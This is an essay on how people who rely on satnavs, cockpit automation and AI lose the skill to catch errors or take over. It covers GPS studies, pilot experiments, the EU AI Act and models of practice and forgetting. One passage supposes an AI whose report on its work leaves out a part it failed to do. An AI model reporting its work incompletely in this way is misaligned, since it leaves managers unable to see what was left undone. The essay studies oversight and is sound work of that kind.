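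A Polish motorist was driving on side roads from Kashubia, in northern Poland, to Warsaw when his car's position on the map jumped off the road and then into a field. At one point he didn't know which way to turn. He was sure that his phone had broken, he writes in Auto Świat's *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści*, but the cause was GPS interference across the region. Someone who made the same mistake might borrow a passenger's phone, which would fail in the same way.

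Taking over is harder in the Canadian Arctic than on a Polish road, where there are signs to follow. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta studied Inuit hunters in Igloolik, Nunavut. His thesis *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta, 2003), whose chapter on GPS he wrote with Eric Higgs, reports that the screen of a GPS receiver freezes within seconds in winter. Experienced hunters could manage without the receiver. In one blizzard, an elder named Airut led a hunting party back to the lake where their cabin stood, and only then asked a companion to find the cabin by GPS. Without the device, they would have guessed and followed the shore.

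Younger hunters relied on GPS more and knew less about wind, snowdrifts and place names. *From map to horizon; from trail to journey* (Aporta, 2005) reports that search and rescue operations increasingly involve young travellers who are lost or stuck and cannot describe over the radio where they are. So even asking an expert to take over requires some of the expert's knowledge. These travellers probably lack it less because of GPS than because they grew up and went to school in a settlement and travel by snowmobile, whereas their grandparents learned it on slow journeys by dog sled. The younger travellers never formed the skill, and this gap in knowledge began before GPS arrived.

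A person can sometimes take over from a machine without doing what it did. Fog on the sea ice hides every landmark, and even expert hunters prefer to stop until it clears. A hunter whose GPS fails in fog needs to know to wait, and to have what it takes to survive in the meantime.

### When the directions are wrong

When a satnav gives bad directions, it has often located the vehicle correctly. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected English-language news reports of 158 serious incidents involving satnavs and map apps, in which 52 people died. They identified a technical cause in 120 cases. In 64 of them, the map had missing or wrong information about the road, most often its surface or width (30 cases) or the height of a bridge (17). None of the identified causes was an error in the vehicle's position.

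In these cases the driver was the only safeguard, and could often see the missing information through the windscreen. One woman who drove into a swamp said she was following the directions and didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can happen without any loss of skill, because a driver can recognise a swamp without having a cognitive map of the area.

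When the reports made clear whether drivers were in their home region, 78% were outside it. This doesn't prove that local knowledge protects drivers, because people use satnavs more in unfamiliar places, but a local driver would know which bridge is too low for a lorry. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers favour deadly accidents, and they don't know what share of all such incidents they found, so their collection shows how these failures happen but not how often.

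Some navigation errors are hard to notice without knowing the terrain. Aporta describes a search party that set out from Igloolik in a blizzard to find an overdue traveller, led by a man following a GPS. An elder named Alianakuluk knew the area well enough to realise that the straight line to the destination ran through ridges of broken ice and towards open water at the edge of the solid ice. He caught up with the leader, took over and steered by the snowdrifts. We have only Alianakuluk's account of what would have happened otherwise, but other experienced hunters also complained that GPS led people into rough ice. O'Connor adds that some hunters can recognise a GPS user's trail because it is perfectly straight.

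### When nothing reports the error

Spoofing means broadcasting fake satellite signals that make a receiver compute a false position. Thieves on American highways have used it to steal millions of dollars' worth of cargo bound for data centres, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report. A jammed satnav usually goes blank or shows nonsense, but a spoofed one can keep showing a believable position with no warning.

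To notice an error like this, a person needs information that doesn't come from the device. The woman walking unaided from the station, described at the start, expected a school on her left and stopped when she found a car park. With turn-by-turn guidance she would not have expected the school. So the experiments on guided walkers matter for oversight even if people keep their general ability to navigate, because people who learn less about a place have less to check the satnav against.

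### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise automatic systems so often lack what they need. Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer can't automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

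Taking over from an automatic system depends on skills that fade with disuse. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching the system may have become a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the output is swinging because of the original fault or because of their own corrections. Operators mostly take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after disuse has reduced it.

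Operators also need to know what the system is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such feel, however skilled they are. Similarly, if a satnav's battery dies halfway across a strange town, a good navigator who has been following it may still have her skills, but she hasn't kept track of where she is.

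Watching for errors is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect errors instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

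Bainbridge argues that it may be impossible for an operator to know when to trust the machine. Managers install a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that its decisions are good. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

She also warned that the first people to supervise automatic plants had once run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", which later generations would never have had. By the same reasoning, the reassuring results from older drivers and experienced doctors are weak evidence about people who start out with satnavs or AI.

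Bainbridge's paper is an argument with supporting examples, and it applies more strongly to some systems than to others. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends an automatic shutdown. The hunter does the equivalent when he waits out the fog. The problem is worst for systems that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in flight. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her paper, argues against treating variation in what people do as a fault to eliminate, because few safety measures would work if people could not adapt. Alianakuluk's detour was one such adaptation.

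### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched the automation on and off. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks but gave no advice.

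The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the sixteen ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. With both off during the arrival, pilots strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

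The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that stores and follows the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Fifteen of the sixteen made at least one significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the radio equipment, but their serious mistakes happened when they lost track of where they were or what came next. A satnav also takes over the job of keeping track of these things from a driver.

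The researchers then introduced instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally report them. The pilots had to find the errors themselves.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
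| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to stalling |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this did little to prevent errors. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so thirteen times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the others.

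The experiment has no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots without automation, so it can't show that these pilots were ever better. A 1971 study that Casner and colleagues build on comes closer to showing a loss. In that study, pilots trained to proficiency and were retested after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

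Casner and colleagues think that pilots can keep these skills by following closely what the automation does. Every couple of minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study had only sixteen pilots, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.09 to 0.83 by the formula used for the Montreal follow-up. The correlation may also arise because good pilots are better at concentrating.

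*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, is less reassuring about hand-flying. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice. It concludes that automation erodes fine control. However, the groups were captains and first officers on long-haul and short-haul fleets, who also differ in other ways, such as age.

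### Catching wrong advice from an AI

Someone reading an AI's answer often has nothing to check it against, whereas pilots can compare one instrument with another. Margondai and colleagues describe automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. Citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), they conclude that such teams often do worse than the better partner would alone. If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, a team would do at least as well as its better member. Most of the experiments used older, simpler AI systems, though, and their results varied enormously, so the size of the problem with current chatbots may be quite different.

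It is also hard to tell from a chatbot's answer when to doubt it. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly rated their confidence at 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right. Hümmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that a fluent explanation makes people more confident in an answer even when it is wrong. In their own small survey, the share of ChatGPT users who thought its answer to the hardest problem was correct was about 14 percentage points higher than the share who thought they could prove it, so some people trusted an answer they didn't think they could prove.

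A person who takes over from a faulty AI may repeat its errors. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had received biased recommendations from an AI showed the same bias when they later decided alone.

These studies show that people often miss an AI's mistakes, but they don't show that long use makes people worse at catching them. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how often they caught its errors. The closest evidence is the experiment in which programmers who learned with AI were worse at debugging, but they were beginners.

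### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act covers these problems in Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, spot abnormal behaviour, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

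Awareness is a modest requirement, since the pilots knew about the instrument faults and still flew off course. The article also covers stopping the system more fully than doing its work afterwards. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires anyone to test whether those people can still do the job unaided.

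The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most of those systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Checking without doing

One objection to Bainbridge's argument is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People can check a completed sudoku that they could never have solved. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, are a stronger example. Once a proof has passed, a mathematician who couldn't have found it can still rely on it, provided that the formal statement expresses the question. In fields like this, an overseer can lose the skill of doing the work and still be able to supervise it.

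A tool can also do the checking. A satnav with reliable data on bridge heights would protect a lorry driver better than years of practice at reading maps. And if the AI makes few enough mistakes, fewer may get through even when the overseer catches a smaller share of them.

A lot of important work cannot be checked quickly. When an AI marks a growth on a colonoscopy screen, the doctor can look at that spot and decide, but if the AI misses one, the doctor can find it only by searching the whole bowel as carefully as if there were no AI. The same problem arises with a legal opinion that overlooks a relevant case.

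An AI's report on its own work can have the same kind of gap. If a missing file stops the AI from doing part of a job and the report doesn't mention this, a manager would have to know what the job involved to suspect that anything had been left out.

A tool that checks another tool helps most when the two fail in different ways. If an AI and the program checking it lack the same information, both will miss the same error. When researchers disabled the warning system, the 747 pilots had to notice problems without it, and none of them knew it was off.

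An overseer also needs a chance to use the skill they have kept. Di Santi and Florida simulated people working with an AI and found that, even when the people lost no skill, a person and an AI together never beat the better of the two working alone. The pair could do so only after the researchers changed the model so that the person's skill contributed to the joint result. This follows from how they built the model and is not evidence about real people, but it fits the case of an expert who signs off an AI's decisions without really working on them.

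### A worked example

Invented numbers show how accuracy and checking trade off. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and a person reviews all of them.

missed errors = decisions × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)

An AI that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of them misses 20. If years of relying on the AI reduce that share to 50%, the reviewer misses 50. But if the AI's accuracy also improves to 99.6%, it makes 40 errors, and the weaker reviewer again misses 20. In this example, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in the AI's accuracy offsets a drop of 30 points in the share of errors the reviewer catches.

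The trade may be less favourable in practice, because errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. At 99% accuracy, the reviewer sees one error in every 100 decisions, and at 99.6% one in every 250. If the boredom that Bainbridge described cut the share of errors caught to 30%, the reviewer would miss 28 of the 40.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct decisions. Suppose the original reviewer, who catches 80 of the 100 errors, also replaces 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions with wrong ones. That adds 99 errors to the 20 the reviewer missed, making 119, compared with 100 if there were no reviewer. This is one way a team can do worse than its better member. The more accurate the AI is, the surer a reviewer has to be before overruling it.

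Now suppose the AI goes offline for about a week and the reviewer has to make 200 of the 10,000 decisions alone. A reviewer in practice gets 95% of them right, and one out of practice gets 85%. The table leaves out good decisions that a reviewer wrongly rejects.

| Reviewer | AI accuracy | Errors missed in 9,800 AI decisions | Errors in 200 unaided decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice (catches 80%) | 99% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
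| Out of practice (catches 50%) | 99% | 49 | 30 | 79 |
| Out of practice (catches 50%) | 99.6% | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The better AI no longer makes up for the reviewer's lack of practice. Even with an AI that never made a mistake, the out-of-practice reviewer would end up with 30 errors, all from the outage, which is as many as the practised reviewer lets through in the whole year.

The result depends on how long the outage lasts. If it affected only 20 decisions, the out-of-practice reviewer with the better AI would let through about 23 errors, compared with 21 for the practised reviewer with the original one, and a further small improvement in the AI would eliminate that difference. The result also depends on whether the work can wait. A bank can postpone 200 loan decisions for a week with little harm, but a hospital cannot do the same with 200 emergency scans.

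## Whether the skill can be kept or recovered, and at what cost

A hospital that cannot postpone emergency scans needs people who are still in practice when the AI goes offline. Staying in practice takes time, because people have to do work that the machine would do faster. Designers of navigation aids have looked for a less time-consuming way to keep people in practice, with devices that still get users to their destination but leave them some of the work.

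### Satnavs that leave the user some work

The simplest change is to reword the directions. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, tested 46 drivers in a simulator. One group heard ordinary instructions to turn at the next intersection. Another heard a landmark and an obvious remark about it, such as "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." A third group heard a landmark and a remark that mentioned something the driver liked, such as a favourite film at the cinema.

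Everyone then drove the same seven-turn route again without directions. Drivers who had heard ordinary instructions made an average of 4.9 errors, compared with 2.3 for those who had heard about landmarks and 1.5 for those who had heard personal remarks. The two landmark groups did not differ significantly. All three groups had kept to their lane and the speed limit about equally well. The difference in their ratings of mental effort fell just short of significance, so the extra words may have demanded slightly more effort. The unaided drive came within an hour of the guided one, which is too soon to show lasting memory.

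Designers can also draw landmarks on the map. The Zurich walkers whom Kapaj and colleagues tested after two years had originally used a map of this kind. *The influence of landmark visualization style on task performance*, the report of that first walk, compared realistic drawings of buildings with abstract ones. Each of the 46 walkers used both styles, on different parts of the route, and took about six minutes with each. They made only eight wrong turns at 460 junctions.

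On average, people learned as much with one style as with the other. Those who rated their own spatial ability low were better at judging the directions between buildings when the drawings were realistic, but those who rated it high were not. Everyone's map had landmarks, so the experiment can't show whether drawing them helps. Adding more landmarks may not help. *Towards neuroadaptive navigation assistance to reduce spatial de-skilling* (Fabrikant, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people using maps with seven landmarks put in more mental effort than people using maps with three or five, but learned no more.

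People may learn more if they choose the landmarks themselves. In Brügger and colleagues' comparison of four satnavs, walkers using two of the versions chose three landmarks and typed a short description of each. The other two versions pointed out three landmarks automatically. On the unaided walk back, 6 of the 32 people who had chosen their own landmarks took a wrong turn, compared with 16 of the 32 who hadn't. Those who typed had to stop two or three times, but their walk to the destination took no longer overall.

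Brügger and colleagues also tried hiding the position dot until the walker pressed a button, but this did not help. Among the people who had landmarks pointed out, ten of the sixteen who had used the button went wrong, compared with six of the sixteen who had always seen the dot. Button users typically pressed it 14 times, so it may have given them another reason to look at the screen. Extra work seems to help when it directs people's attention to the street.

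### Following a sound

An audio beacon indicates the direction of a destination, and people find their own way there. Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking GPS navigation*, sent 53 people to find five places on Microsoft's campus. Some heard a clip-clop sound that seemed to come from the next place, plus a "ting" when they pointed the phone roughly towards it. The others followed spoken directions, which an experimenter read out because navigation apps could not handle the campus footpaths.

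Of the 53 people, 24 were interns who had been on the campus for less than three weeks. The interns who followed the beacon learned the layout much better. When they pointed to the five places from a spot they had not pointed from before, they were off by an average of 34 degrees, compared with 51 for interns who had followed directions. On a blank map, they marked the places an average of 86 metres from their true positions, compared with 178 for those who had followed directions. Staff who had worked there for at least six months gained little from the beacon, presumably because they already knew the campus.

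Beacon users chose more varied routes but walked no further, about 2.3 kilometres in all. Clemenson and colleagues did not compare how long the walks took. The size of the gain is uncertain because about a dozen interns used each aid. The team included Microsoft researchers testing a Microsoft app.

The gain was in knowledge of the layout. A similar aid, Ishikawa and Takahashi's arrow, had not improved students' memory for street scenes in Tokyo.

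### Route preview

Turn-by-turn guidance is the standard mode in the main map apps, but many walkers use the route preview instead, which shows the whole route and the user's position but doesn't announce turns or rotate the map. Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, surveyed 222 Americans who used navigation apps on foot. Of these, 44% preferred the preview, and 76% preferred it in familiar areas.

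Savino and colleagues then tested both modes with students who had recently enrolled at a university in Melbourne. They assigned each student one mode at random and one of twenty routes of about 1.5 kilometres. A fellow student walked behind, counting the navigator's errors and glances at the phone. At the end, the navigator sketched the route from memory. The researchers analysed data from 195 people.

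| Average per person | Route preview | Turn-by-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| Looks at the phone | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| Turns sketched correctly | 87% | 86% |
| Other changes of direction sketched correctly | 84% | 81% |

The preview did not measurably increase errors, but it did not measurably improve learning either. Savino and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect only what they call a large effect. By the formula used earlier to plan a satnav trial, a study with two groups of about 97 people can reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, or about eight percentage points in the turns sketched correctly. The preview could have produced a smaller gain that the study missed. Most people in both groups sketched nearly the whole route correctly, which left little room for improvement.

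Savino and colleagues say that the preview encourages greater cognitive engagement, but nothing they measured shows this. The preview still chooses the route and shows the user's position, so the user has less to do than with a paper map. They did not compare walking times.

### Training and recovery

These experiments tested what people learned about one place on one day. Nobody appears to have tested whether using such an aid for years preserves a person's general ability. Training studies last longer and show that older people can improve with practice.

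Marquardt, Kuehn and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a smartphone‐assisted real‐world wayfinding training on spatial memory performance*, tested a training app with eight healthy older adults on a medical campus in Magdeburg, Germany. In two sessions, participants walked repeatedly from a fixed starting point to a target and back. In four more, they planned their own routes to several targets. The app showed the targets on a map, which disappeared when participants set off. They could reopen it, but did so less often as the training went on.

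The larger study, *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency* (Marquardt, Vockert and colleagues, 2025), trained 38 healthy people aged 62 to 84 in navigation for three weeks. They became better at pointing to places in a virtual copy of the campus and at drawing a map of it. Twenty others, who walked the same distance without having to navigate, did not improve. The training made no difference to scores on a word-learning test.

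Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the training improves wayfinding ability. But they tested participants on the campus where the training took place, so participants could have improved at pointing and map drawing only because they had learned that campus.

The researchers did not choose people whose navigation had declined, so the study did not test recovery from satnav use. None of the studies described so far shows recovery from a loss that satnavs caused, and recovery will be hard to demonstrate while the loss is in doubt. Researchers would first have to record a decline in heavy satnav users, then have them navigate unaided and see whether their scores in new places returned to the earlier level.

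### What regulators ask of pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has acted without that kind of proof. Its 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encourages airlines to include hand-flying in both training and ordinary flights. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had found more manual handling errors in flight data and feared that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover control of an aircraft. The agency suggested hand-flying when workload is low, and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing.

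The European regulator, EASA (2013), similarly reminded airlines of the importance of hand-flying in simulator training and, when appropriate, in flight, but its recommendations are not mandatory. In 2017 the FAA issued another alert, urging airlines to encourage hand-flying while leaving crews to judge when it is safe, according to *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017). The FAA asked airlines to put this into their operating policy, teach it on the ground and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. It has also proposed guidance that covers both monitoring the automation and flying by hand, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*.

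There is better evidence that pilots need practice than that these measures provide it. One FAA paper on hand-flying cites an experiment on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues for the conclusion that skills such as navigating and recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced". But the experiment tested each pilot only once, so it could not show how quickly those skills eroded. The older study that found losses after four months without flying is better support. The rise in handling errors also has other possible explanations, such as changes in pilots' experience or in how airlines record errors.

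Pilots may also need to practise other skills more than hand-flying, because Casner's pilots had more trouble with navigation and faulty instruments. A pilot who takes the controls while the computer still supplies the route gets little practice at either. Crews also choose quiet moments for hand-flying, but real failures can happen at busy ones. Simulators can recreate difficult situations without risk to passengers, but airlines have to pay for the time.

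### Working without the AI

A clinic could follow the pilots' example by having doctors do some of their work without AI. The patients they see on those days would lose the benefit of AI. Judging by the Norwegian colonoscopy study, experienced doctors' patients would lose little, but inexperienced doctors, who probably need the practice most, would miss more polyps.

Another option is to attempt the task first and consult the AI afterwards. This gives people practice on every case, and an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The results of Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment and of the guided mathematics tutor give some support for this approach. However, it loses most of the time that the AI would have saved. Some tasks are also hard to do twice. A doctor who examined the bowel alone and then again with AI would prolong an unpleasant procedure.

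A third proposal is to test people regularly with the AI switched off. Di Santi and Florida turn the results into a rate of change:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between tests

Di Santi and Florida propose that organisations should get the best joint performance they can from people and AI without letting the drift in people's scores become negative. Drift is the rate at which a score changes, so a doctor whose score falls from 80 to 74 in six months has a drift of −1 point a month. They have tested this proposal only in a computer simulation.

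Skill loss is difficult to measure in real work because results vary so much by chance. In Poland, doctors' average adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size in one doctor, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. All nineteen Polish doctors together did fewer than 820 in the three months before AI was introduced. A clinic could get an answer sooner by testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already identified the growths.

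However, the doctors would know they were being tested and would presumably try harder than usual. The test would show whether they could still do the job unaided, but not whether they did it carefully on an ordinary day, so clinics would need to check both.

### How much practice is enough

A simple model shows how practice and forgetting might balance. Let s be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and p the share of the work they do unaided. Each week, practice closes part of the gap between their skill and mastery, and forgetting removes part of the skill they have:

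weekly change in s = p × a × (1 − s) − d × s

Here a is the speed of learning and d the speed of forgetting. Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

s = pa / (pa + d)

The table uses invented values, a = 0.10 and d = 0.02. The last column assumes that a task takes twice as long without the AI, so someone who does a fifth of their tasks unaided needs 20% more time than someone who always uses it.

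| Share done unaided (p) | Skill settles at | Weeks to get halfway there | Extra working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 17 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 34 | None |

The first hours of practice add the most skill. Doing a fifth of the work unaided instead of none raises final skill by 0.50, while going from half the work to all of it adds only 0.12 and takes much more time. Skill also returns faster than it is lost. An expert who cuts unaided work from all to a fifth takes 17 weeks to lose half of what they will eventually lose, but would regain half of the loss within about five weeks of returning to full practice.

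These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for navigation. At p = 0.2, skill would settle at 0.80 if d were 0.005, and at 0.29 if d were 0.05, so the same small amount of practice could be plenty or far too little. To estimate d, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly after a change in how much they navigate unaided. The value of d probably also differs between parts of a skill, as it seems to have for the pilots who stopped flying for four months.

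The model also leaves out any lasting benefit of having once mastered a skill. If an expert with a skill of 0.83 and a complete beginner both do a fifth of their work unaided, the model puts the expert at 0.54 and the beginner at 0.44 after a year, and both eventually reach 0.50. Real experts with decades of practice may keep far more skill than that. If they do, using AI too early would be worse than overusing it later.

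In more complicated models, practice may not easily repair the damage. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge as contributing to each other, with AI altering the links between them. Under some assumptions, if reasoning contributes less to knowledge, the stable level at which both would otherwise settle disappears. The researchers describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis, and say that early studies of AI do not establish that any decline persists after people stop using it.

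### Which skills, and who decides

If Di Santi and Florida's condition applied to every skill, an office could not let its staff get worse at long division. The expense of keeping a skill is easiest to justify when a failure could do serious harm before anyone else can step in. This applies to airline pilots and travellers on the sea ice, but not to most people using a satnav in a city.

An organisation does not have to keep everyone in practice if an expert can arrive in time. Suppose it can do a fifth of its work without AI. In the model, if everyone does a fifth of their own tasks unaided, they all end up at 0.50. If one person in five does all their work unaided, that person stays at 0.83 and the others eventually lose the skill. The second arrangement suits a hospital that can send difficult scans to a specialist, but not aircraft or any other job where the person on the spot has to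 act at once. It also requires the other staff to recognise when they need the specialist, which takes some skill.

Adults can reasonably decide for themselves how much to rely on a satnav in town, because they bear most of the consequences of getting lost. Employers, however, gain the time that AI saves, while patients or customers bear much of the harm when an unpractised person has to take over. That is a good reason for regulators to set minimum requirements for dangerous work. In aviation, the regulator gives advice, the airline writes the policy and the crew decides when to practise, but airlines can get away with doing little if the advice isn't binding. A required test of unaided skill would be harder to neglect, and each employer could still choose the cheapest way to prepare its staff for it.

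Children cannot weigh up the loss of a skill they have never had, so parents and schools have to decide for them, as the English guidance on calculators expects schools to do.

App makers also influence the outcome by choosing which mode to offer first. In Savino and colleagues' survey, 73% of people preferred different modes for different journeys. An app could open in route preview on streets its user often walks and keep turn-by-turn guidance one tap away. In Melbourne, that would not have led walkers to make more navigation errors, but it would not have taught them measurably more about the route either.
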